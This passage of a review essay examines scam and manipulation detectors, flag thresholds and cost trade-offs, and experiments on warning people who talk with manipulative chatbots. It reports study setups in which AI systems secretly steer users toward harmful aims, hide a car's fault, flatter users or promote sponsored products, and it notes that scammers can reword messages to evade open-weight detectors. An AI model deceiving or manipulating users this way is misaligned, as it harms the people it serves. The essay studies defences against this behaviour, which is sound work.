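For comparison, 100 people judged 12 conversations without the detector. They recognised 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the honest conversations, and often answered that they weren't sure.

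Adnan and colleagues credit much of their detector's success to its memory, a summary of the conversation. A version that saw only the last six messages caught 48.2% of the romance frauds, but it made a single decision at the end of each conversation, while the full detector checked repeatedly. When the researchers removed the summary but kept the repeated checks, recall was still 95.2%. The summary's clearer benefit was speed. With it, the first flag came after about nine messages on average, compared with 14 without it.

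Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The romance frauds had a median length of 469 messages, while the 150 honest conversations had a median of eight and a maximum of 32. The tests therefore give little evidence of how often the detector would flag a real online relationship that lasts for months.

All four false alarms among the 150 honest conversations came from wrong-number messages, in which a stranger texts by mistake and keeps chatting. Scammers use the same opening. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested commercial tools and several language models on scam messages posted on Reddit, and found that the tools and models systematically missed scams that only ask for a reply. Such a message may contain no link or request for money, so there is little to detect until the conversation has gone further. A detector can wait for more evidence,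 but then its warning may arrive too late. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between recall and timeliness for phone scams.

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the student's situation. The researchers wrote 300 conversations between renters and people offering homes, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. At each turn, five language models chose whether to let the conversation continue, advise a check, warn the renter or stop. They also had to name what was wrong. One model intervened in none of the scams and another in 96.3% of them.

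The models often intervened but named the wrong problem. They had particular trouble with scams in which the contact uses details of a real home but has no right to let it. If a warning names the wrong problem, the student could check the wrong thing. For example, she might confirm that a letting agent exists and then pay a deposit for a flat the agent doesn't manage.

Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, monitored an AI that was selling a used car to another AI. The seller had instructions to hide the car's failing transmission, which could cost about $6,000 to fix. A very small language model compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and alerted the buyer if it found signs of concealment. The researchers checked 60 alerts and judged 50 correct, a precision of 83.3%. They did not check the messages that raised no alert, so recall is unknown. A real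 buyer would also rarely see a seller's reasoning.

Some tests of scam tools don't use a real detector. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) proposes showing people a scam score and a prediction of what a scammer would say next, which they can compare with the real reply. Among 78 participants, those who saw these aids judged 95.2% of cases correctly, compared with 89.6% for those who did not. But the researchers set the scores by hand, knowing which conversations were scams, and based the predictions on the actual next messages. The result shows how much a nearly perfect detector might help, but a real one would sometimes mislead people.

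### Who should run the detector

A chatbot's provider is best placed to see what the chatbot is doing, because it knows the chatbot's instructions and may be able to read its reasoning. The DISARM interface and the car-sale monitor relied on this kind of access. But a provider that earns commission on hotel bookings has little reason to warn users that its chatbot favours certain hotels. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue for a separate monitor that does not share the provider's incentives.

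When the deceiver is an outsider, such as a fake landlord, a platform's interests are closer to those of its users, because a listing site loses trust if scammers thrive on it. The site can also compare accounts and notice when the same photographs appear under different names, which a tool on the student's phone could not do. But the site needs listings, and false alarms drive away honest landlords, so it may prefer to warn less often than its users would like.

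The drawback is that the platform has to analyse private messages. Simons (2026), in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, reported that Google would offer an optional mode in its Messages app that uses cloud analysis to look for scams. A user can turn this on without the agreement of the people who write to them.

An independent tool on the user's own device would avoid both the conflict of interest and the need to send conversations elsewhere. Privacy matters a great deal because a monitor has to read everything. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet the prototype Poonsiriwong and colleagues built ran its classifier on the researchers' server. A model with 70 billion parameters is too large for an ordinary phone, and Adnan and colleagues' main model has 671 billion.

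Smaller models have so far been less reliable. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) found that models small enough to run on a user's device often lacked the accuracy and grasp of context needed to detect phone scams. It proposes removing private details from a conversation before sending it to a larger model. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) instead uses federated learning, in which devices improve a shared model without uploading the conversations. The monitor in the car sale had only two billion parameters, but its task was easier because it could read the seller's reasoning.

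Independence also does not make a monitor trustworthy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. A company that monitored many conversations could learn which users are easiest to steer and use its warnings to steer them. The researchers therefore want outside auditors to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

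Open-weight detectors make such audits easier, but scammers can also download them and reword a message until the detector no longer flags it. The rental test does not show how well a detector would catch messages reworded this way, because Xu and colleagues kept the scammers' messages fixed.

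## How sensitive a flag should be

Whoever runs a detector has to choose a threshold, the score at which it flags a message. Lowering it catches more deception but produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how people respond to the warnings.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all messages that a detector sorts correctly. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three major 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three.

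Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when deception is rare. In the main Diplomacy test, 920 of the 1,000 messages were honest, so a detector that never raised a flag would have been right 92% of the time. CTRL-D, which combines a message's wording with estimates of what each player stands to gain, was right about 94% of the time. The researchers also asked a language model, Llama, directly whether each sender was being deceptive. Llama was right only about 55% of the time, but it caught about 44 of the 80 lies, more than twice as many as CTRL-D.

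Wongkamjan and colleagues published the precision, recall and F1 of their detectors. The other figures in the table are calculated from those results. The first and last rows show two imaginary detectors that ignore the message.

| Detector | Lies caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 920) | Accuracy | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 92.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CTRL-D | 19 | 1 | 93.8% | 0.380 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
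| CTRL-D with a stronger text model | 33 | 10 | 94.3% | 0.537 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Llama, asked directly | 44 | 412 | 55.2% | 0.161 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Flags everything | 80 | 920 | 8.0% | 0.148 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Flores and colleagues point out that ranking detectors by accuracy means treating misses and false alarms as equally bad. In their example of prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill the patient, and a false positive may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. For the student looking for a flat, treating them as equally bad would mean that a needless warning is as bad as losing a $1,000 deposit.

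### Giving recall more weight

F1 ignores the honest messages that a detector correctly leaves alone, so a detector can't earn a high score by doing nothing. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (2019), which describes a detector for fake dating profiles, suggests using a more general version called F-beta:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

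The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. When β is 1, the formula becomes F1.

CTRL-D has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.2375, so its F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.2375 ÷ (0.95 + 0.2375) = 0.380. Llama has a precision of 0.095 and a recall of 0.551, and its F1 is only 0.161. When β is 2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, CTRL-D scores 5 × 0.95 × 0.2375 ÷ (4 × 0.95 + 0.2375) = 0.28, and Llama also scores 0.28. When β is 3, Llama scores 0.37 and CTRL-D scores 0.26.

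The last row of the table shows a problem with using F-beta this way. The detector in that row flags every message, so its flags give no information about which messages are lies. It has a recall of 100% and a precision of 8%, the share of lies in the test. Yet it scores 0.30 when β is 2, beating both Llama and CTRL-D, and it beats every other detector in the table when β is 3.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle warn in *A Review of the F-Measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, and that the measure should match the objectives. If the objective is to reduce harm, β is an awkward way to express it, because it does not specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more lie.

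### Comparing costs directly

Llama caught about 25 more lies than CTRL-D but raised 411 more false alarms, or 16 to 17 for each extra lie caught. The extra flags are worthwhile only if missing a lie is at least roughly 17 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Anyone who cares enough about missed lies to prefer Llama to CTRL-D should prefer a warning on every message. That would catch the 36 lies Llama misses and add 508 false alarms, or about 14 for each extra lie caught. Llama's flags are only slightly better than chance, so it is a poor option however one weighs missed lies against false alarms.

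CTRL-D with the stronger text model offers a much better trade, adding less than one false alarm for each extra lie it catches. Of the five detectors in the table, it causes the least total harm from errors whenever a missed lie is between about 0.6 and 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The dating study shows a similar trade-off for real scams. Its detector has three parts, one each for a profile's personal details, pictures and description. The researchers tested it on 1,099 scam profiles and 2,874 real ones, and considered several ways of combining the three parts' outputs. They don't give every count, but the missing ones can be calculated from the results for the separate parts.

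| When the detector flags a profile | Scam profiles flagged | Real profiles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts suspect it | about 400 (36%) | 0 |
| At least two parts suspect it | 910 (83%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| A weighted vote of the parts is against it | 1,021 (93%) | 40 (1.4%) |
| Any one part suspects it | 1,077 (98%) | about 263 (9%) |

The first steps towards higher recall add few false alarms. Requiring two votes instead of three catches about 510 more scammers and wrongly flags four more real people. The last step, from the weighted vote to any single vote, catches 56 more scammers and wrongly flags about 223 more real people. That is about four false alarms for each extra scammer, still a far better rate than Llama's. However, scammers made up more than a quarter of the test profiles. On a site where they were rarer, each step would catch fewer scammers for the same number of false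 alarms.

### A rule for when to flag

These comparisons assume that a flag always prevents the harm, but many people will ignore the warning or find it unconvincing. A rule for flagging a single message has to allow for this. Let *p* be the probability that the message is deceptive, *L* the loss if the person falls for it, *h* the chance a warning prevents that loss, and *c* the loss caused by warning someone about an honest message.

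If the message is deceptive, a warning saves *hL* on average. If it is honest, a warning costs *c*. The expected saving is therefore *p* × *hL* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. A warning is worthwhile when

*p* × *hL* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* ÷ (*hL* + *c*)

Suppose the student would lose $1,000, a warning has a 20% chance of stopping her, and a needless warning costs her $2 worth of time and worry. The threshold is then 2 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000 + 2) = 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. If 100 students each received a message with a 1% chance of being a scam, an average of one message would be a scam. Warning all of them would save $200 on average and cost the other 99 students $198 in total, so the flag would be worthwhile even though it was wrong 99 times out of 100.

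The result depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| The possible loss is $100 | 9.1% |
| Only 2% of warnings prevent the loss | 9.1% |
| A false alarm costs $50 | 20.0% |

The $50 figure is plausible. If one in ten needless warnings made a student lose a flat worth $500 more to her than the next best one, the average cost of a needless warning would be $50, not counting her time.

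The rule applies a general result from decision theory. Flores and colleagues describe a cost model that dates to 1922, in which the best threshold equals the relative cost of a false alarm. Since users rarely know these costs exactly, they recommend testing a detector over a range of plausible thresholds rather than just one, and they derive versions of two standard scores that do this. For the student, a range from 1% to 20% would cover all the cases in the table.

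Their result also requires the detector to be calibrated. For example, about 10% of the messages it gives a 10% chance of being deceptive should actually be deceptive. Calibration can fail when a detector moves from a test to ordinary use, because deception is usually much rarer there. Suppose half the messages in a test are scams, and the detector correctly gives one message a 50% chance of being deceptive. Where only one message in 100 is a scam, a message with the same evidence has just a 1% chance of being deceptive.

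When Adnan and colleagues tested their scam detector on a set of conversations that were nearly half scams, 96.9% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of conversations were scams and the error rates stayed the same, about 27% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because the researchers observed only four false alarms. Their 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 1.0% to 6.7%, which corresponds to between 50% and 13% of flags being correct. They also say that neither of their main test sets measures false alarms on honest conversations that arrive through the same channels as scams.

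### When more flags protect fewer people

The rule treats *h* as fixed, so each warning is assumed to be equally persuasive no matter how many others a person has seen. If people take warnings less seriously as false alarms accumulate, a detector with higher recall may protect fewer people.

Imagine two detectors, A and B, that each process 10,000 offers, of which 1% are deceptive:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
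|---|---|---|
| Deceptive offers flagged (of 100) | 30 (30%) | 90 (90%) |
| Honest offers flagged (of 9,900) | about 10 (0.1%) | 1,980 (20%) |
| Precision | 75% | 4.3% |

If people heed half of A's warnings, A protects 15 of the 100 people who receive a deceptive offer. B warns 90 of them, so it can protect more people than A even if they heed its warnings much less often, as long as they heed more than one in six (15 ÷ 90). But only about one in 23 of B's flags is correct, so people might well heed fewer than one in six.

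When the cost of false alarms is counted, people must heed a larger share of B's warnings for B to be the better choice. If each deceptive offer would cost its victim $1,000 and each false alarm costs $2, B's false alarms cost $3,960 and A's cost about $20. People would then have to heed about 21% of B's warnings. If a false alarm costs $10, the figure rises to about 39%.

People who follow a warning without checking the offer would also turn down honest ones. If they heeded one in six of B's warnings, whether or not the offer was honest, B would protect 15 people but lead others to turn down 330 honest offers. A would protect the same number and lead people to turn down about five.

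An experiment on industrial-style alarms suggests that a stricter detector can leave fewer dangers unaddressed. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared several alarm systems while people worked on two tasks at once. They counted joint misses, where the person and the alarm system together failed to deal with a real problem. The system with a single alarm and a strict threshold had the fewest joint misses, even though by design it missed more problems on its own than the other systems did.

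*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports contrary evidence from a flight experiment. Student pilots performed a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. They complied less with the alerts as false alarms became more common, but a system with four false alarms for every miss still improved their accuracy. The researchers concluded that systems prone to misses are harmful and that a higher rate of false alarms can be justified. However, Detector B would produce 198 false alarms for each deceptive offer it missed, a far higher ratio than the four in that system.

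If each new warning weakens the rest, deciding on each message separately no longer makes sense. Flores and colleagues distinguish separate decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as allocating intensive care beds. A person's limited attention resembles such a quota. A messaging app could assume that a person will take only two or three warnings a month seriously, and reserve those warnings for the most suspicious messages. The relevant measure would then be the detector's precision on those few messages.

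### For and against accepting false alarms

Tan and colleagues favour catching more scams, even if that means more false alarms. They expect their system to raise many false alarms in practice, because honest messages from unknown numbers, such as sales calls or notices from the authorities, often resemble scams. They think this is reasonable because a false alarm is an inconvenience, whereas a missed scam can cause "significant, often irrecoverable financial losses". They add that a real authority with something urgent to say usually has another way to reach the person.

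Their argument works well for a bank or a tax office, which can write again or send a letter. It is weaker for private individuals. A landlord with five applicants has no reason to pursue a student who stops replying, and someone who texts the student after meeting her at a party may give up.

Wongkamjan and colleagues rejected Llama as "too sensitive to be useful". Each player in the labelled Diplomacy games received an average of about 206 messages. At the error rates from the main test, Llama would have flagged about 93 of these, and only five or six of the flags would have been correct. CTRL-D would have raised two or three flags, nearly all of them correct.

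The two positions are compatible. High losses can justify many false alarms if the detector catches many more scams in return, but not if it flags honest and deceptive messages at nearly the same rate. Such a detector gives people about as much information as a general reminder to be careful.

The best threshold may also depend on who runs the detector. According to *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud*, a dating site should keep false alarms low to avoid losing honest users, and can rely on users' reports to find the scammers it misses. A tool that people install for themselves should flag more readily, since they lose little by missing one potential partner and can ignore the tool or switch it off. Such a tool could let users set their own tolerance for risk.

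This reasoning covers only the harm to the site or the user. The person behind an honest profile also loses when others avoid them, and has no say in how sensitive the flag is. False alarms also don't affect everyone equally. Two real profiles were wrongly flagged by both the two-vote rule and the weighted vote. One belonged to someone who was widowed, a status many scammers claim, and the other to someone of mixed race, which was slightly more common among the scam profiles than the real ones.

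A platform's own interests can push the threshold very high. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud, according to internal documents that Horwitz (2025) described for Reuters. If a ban would prevent all the harm, the cost rule justifies this threshold only when banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue.

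That may be a reasonable trade-off for a business that depends on advertising, but Meta also loses revenue when it bans fraudsters. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of company revenue in the first half of 2025, including revenue from honest advertisements blocked by mistake. A Meta spokesman said that this was not a hard limit and that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. A flag that only prompts a question would need a much lower threshold than a ban.

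### Graded alarms

A system can use more than one threshold, applying light friction when it has a slight suspicion and heavier friction when the evidence is stronger. The cost rule shows where to switch between them.

Suppose the student's bank can either show a short note or hold her payment overnight. As before, the note prevents 20% of losses and costs $2 when the landlord is honest. The hold prevents 60% of losses but costs $40 when he is honest, because she might lose a real flat. Compared with the note, the hold prevents another $400 of a $1,000 loss on average and adds $38 to the cost of a false alarm. The hold is therefore better when the probability of a scam, *p*, exceeds 38 ÷ (400 + 38), or about 9%. The bank would do nothing below 1%, show the note between 1% and 9%, and hold the payment above 9%.

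Most tests of graded alarms come from research on industrial and security work, and vary only the alarm's colour and wording. In a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*), 44 students monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing sums. An alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and raised 68 alerts. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check it themselves.

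One group saw the same red alarm for every alert. The other groups saw different colours depending on how likely the container was to be faulty, with messages such as "potentially too high" for the weakest alerts. The researchers told everyone how often each colour was right.

| Alarm system | Colour | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
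| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Both graded systems led to fewer wrong decisions. The figures in the table imply about 22 needless repairs with the single alarm, and about ten and nine with the graded ones. But the students did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and the researchers considered misses the more serious error for safety.

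The main attraction of a graded alarm is that a mild alert warns only that something may be amiss, so it doesn't seem mistaken when an offer turns out to be honest. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people might therefore keep trusting the stronger alarms. The students did act on every red alarm in the graded systems, but they almost completely ignored the yellow alerts in the three-level version.

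Participants in that experiment had good reason to ignore an alert that was right 18% of the time. They lost two points for either kind of mistake, so the best threshold for acting on an alert was 50%. When missing a fraud could cost $1,000 and a false alarm costs $2, an 18% chance of fraud is far above the best threshold. People who treated scam warnings as participants treated those alerts would ignore many that they ought to check.

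The three-level system may also have helped simply by acting as a single alarm with a stricter threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues noted that students might have treated yellow as if it meant that everything was fine. Zirk and colleagues later tested this explanation. The three-level system and a strict single alarm both helped people tell real problems from false ones better than a sensitive single alarm did, but only the strict single alarm also reduced joint misses.

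Other tests give little support for graded alerts. The student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, people could look up whether an alarm was correct, as the student might by calling a letting agency. Graded alarms showed no advantage over a single alarm when checking became more costly.

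In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated system. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, they could inspect the evidence themselves. The system used either a single alarm, which labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", or a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications.

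The two formats gave similar results when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time. At 90%, the students did better with the single alarm, and those using the graded one distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones less well than the system did alone. Students working with the 70% system still preferred the graded alarm, saying in interviews that they wanted more information. Each reliability level had only six students, so a larger test may not find the same differences.

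There is even less evidence on graded scam warnings. *ORACLE* (2026) describes a detector that tracks a person's app use and labels the situation normal, risky or a scam. Its evaluation counts "risky" and "scam" as the same alert, so it doesn't show whether a separate "risky" label is useful.

Meta has used a graded response on advertisers. According to Horwitz, likely scammers below the 95% threshold have to pay more to win an advertising auction. Meta's spokesman said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The surcharge may keep some fraudulent advertisements off the site, but it does not warn the people who see the rest.

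## What warnings do to people talking with a manipulative AI

The best threshold for a flag depends partly on how often a warning changes what people do. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots existed, in experiments on forewarning, or telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them.

Wood and Quinn (2003) combined the results of these experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed* and found that people who were warned before hearing a message resisted it more than people who were not. An earlier review of 12 experiments (Benoit, 1998) put the average correlation between warning and resistance at 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers commonly call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

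Before people heard the message, a warning could move them towards the view they expected to hear, if the topic mattered little to them. Wood and Quinn suggest that the warning made people afraid of seeming gullible, and that agreeing early made the message's influence look smaller. This agreement does not seem to last once they hear the message.

The resistance has two main explanations. People may use the warning to prepare counterarguments, particularly on a topic that affects them. Or they may resent the pressure and reject the message without thinking much about its content. Either way, they might resist a sound argument as much as a misleading one. The experiments used messages that contradicted people's existing views, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a manipulator agrees with its victim.

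### Naming the tactics during a conversation

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with DISARM, their interface for exposing a chatbot's tactics. They asked 488 people in the United States to rate how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each person then chose a topic from the statements they believed least and were least sure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful aim, such as making risky decisions with their money.

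After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice in the middle of the screen that warned them the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. After a short tutorial, a label appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden aim behind it. A summary in the style of a nutrition label showed how much of the conversation was manipulative. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without any of this.

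| | No warnings | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in that belief rating (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| "Had good intentions" (1–7 scale) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice was biased (1–7 scale) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot was capable (1–7 scale) | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Plan to act on the advice (1–7 scale) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The warnings reduced the average shift in belief by 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.9 to 16.3 points, so the warnings removed somewhere between half and all of the shift. Among people who saw the warnings, the standard deviation was 22.6 points, so some still moved a long way towards the chatbot's aim and others moved away from it.

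The experiment's flags were nearly ideal because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, not from a detector. Nobody talked to an honest chatbot, so the results cannot show how much good advice people would reject after a false alarm. Participants also received the notice, labels, explanations and summary together, so any one of these might have produced most of the effect.

Smith and colleagues grouped all 1,927 messages from the people who used DISARM by the type of response to the chatbot. A message could belong to more than one group.

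| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Disputing the advice | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Trying to change how the chatbot responds | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
| Expressing doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

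The 40.5% is only a rough measure of how people behave after a warning. The total appears to include messages people sent before the notice, which at three per person would be about 37% of all messages. On the other hand, some of the messages counted as resistance may not have been resistance. Requests for specifics, such as "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs", made up 11.8% of messages, but someone who asks a chatbot promoting risky investments for specifics may be going along with it.

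Smith and colleagues did not sort the messages of people who saw no warnings, so it is unclear whether DISARM made people push back more. Among people who used DISARM, those who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Arguing may have protected the others, or people who are hard to persuade may argue more. Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which way a person's belief moved.

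### A general warning before the conversation

DISARM relies on detecting what a chatbot is doing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), Orchinik and Rand tested a much simpler warning that requires no detector. In two experiments, a total of 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political topic, talked to an AI that tried to change it, and then gave their opinion again. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

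Before the conversation, some participants read a one-paragraph warning that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which position the AI would argue for.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
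| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| AI model | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
| Topic | Housing policy | One of 15, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty |
| Effect of the general warning (0–100 scale) | 1.8 points less persuasion | 3.2 points less |
| Effect of adding the AI's aim to the warning | Not tested | 3.5 points less than with no warning |

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of warning, then combined the percentages. When they combined the effects in points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning.

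Neither percentage is exact, because the two methods weight the topics differently and some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the AI usually argued for the milder answer. If part of the shift would have happened without the AI's arguments, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw figures imply. It is much more certain that the warning had some effect than that it halved persuasion.

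Naming the AI's aim in the warning had no detectable added effect, but the second experiment was too small to settle whether it helps. The margin of error for the difference between the two warnings is about three points either way, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics, so the data can't rule out that naming the aim would double the effect.

Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning made people wary of political persuasion in particular. But a warned person could dismiss sound advice in the conversation that follows without changing their general opinion of AI. The topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so people who changed their minds less were not necessarily deceived less.

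A test of discernment would need to include an AI that tells people something true and useful. Other researchers, for example, have used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. If a warning halved that effect too, some people would keep false beliefs they might otherwise have given up. Orchinik and Rand leave such cases to future work.

### A banner about flattery

A third experiment had a less encouraging result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship.

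One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made it seem slightly less objective. But neither had a statistically significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

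Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings changed how people saw the AI but not its influence on them. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it sounds, because the two effects were nearly the same size. Warnings lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant.

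The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth detecting. Three of their four comparisons of the chatbot's influence with a flattery warning and with no label cannot rule out a benefit of that size. The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattery, so it does not show how much the flattery influenced people. If flattery shifted people by 0.3 standard deviations, a warning that halved that shift would have an effect of only 0.15.

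### Why the results differ

Two more experiments help explain the disagreement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it stating that the chatbot was an AI, which the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people since 2 August 2026. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's aim and part of its instructions added, including the instruction to hide that aim.

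Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. When people knew the chatbot's aim and instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a warning on people choosing an e-book with a chatbot's help. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and told the chatbot to promote them. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. When people were warned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

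| Experiment | What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Each tactic and the hidden aim | From the third reply | Shift in belief fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be used to persuade, and in one group the AI's aim | Before the chat | Shift in political opinion fell by about half |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim and instructions | Before and throughout | Shift in support for a policy fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points |
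| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the AI was promoting | Before and throughout | Choice of sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The AI may flatter them | Throughout | No significant change in belief in being right |

The first three results may differ less than they seem to. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, DISARM removed about half to all of the shift, the general political warning removed 33% to 58%, and the disclosure of aim and instructions removed about 35% to 73%. These ranges overlap, so it is too early to conclude that a detailed warning during the chat works better than a short one beforehand.

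What a warning is about seems to matter more than its timing or level of detail. Warnings worked both before and during a conversation, so timing doesn't explain why some failed. A lack of detail doesn't explain it either, because the warning to shoppers failed even though they knew exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without giving the AI's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of a warning's subject directly by keeping the chatbot the same and changing only the disclosure. Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no effect, while telling them what it was trying to do halved its influence. But the fuller disclosure added the AI's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim all at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

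It might also matter whether people have to stop and read the warning. The flattery banner could sit above the chat, while DISARM's notice interrupted the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made people stay on the disclosure card for at least ten seconds. The card with only the AI label had no effect, even though it imposed the same wait and 97.8% of people remembered the label afterwards. Interruption is not enough on its own. None of these experiments compared the same warning with and without an interruption, so an interruption may still help when the warning contains something useful.

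The flattery experiment also differs from the political ones because its chatbot told people they were already right. In the political experiments, people who became defensive would keep their original view and so resist the AI. With a flattering chatbot, keeping that view means agreeing with the chatbot. This could explain why the warning did so little, but no experiment has tested it by giving the same warning about an AI that agrees and one that disagrees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found some indirect evidence against this explanation. Their disclosure prompted people to look for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, with no sign that this effect depended on whether people had favoured the policy beforehand.

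Ibrahim and colleagues offer three other explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a warning does not change. People may believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves. Or a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the AI, which makes them rely on it more. The data offer some support for the first explanation, because people felt as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. The experiment did not measure the other two.

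The shoppers may have had little reason to resist. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest, and a person could reasonably accept a recommendation they knew was paid for. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people who had seen the warning kept their choice about as often as other participants. A warning about a fake landlord gives the student looking for a flat a much stronger reason to stop, because ignoring it could cost her the deposit. None of these experiments put people's own savings at risk.

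### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

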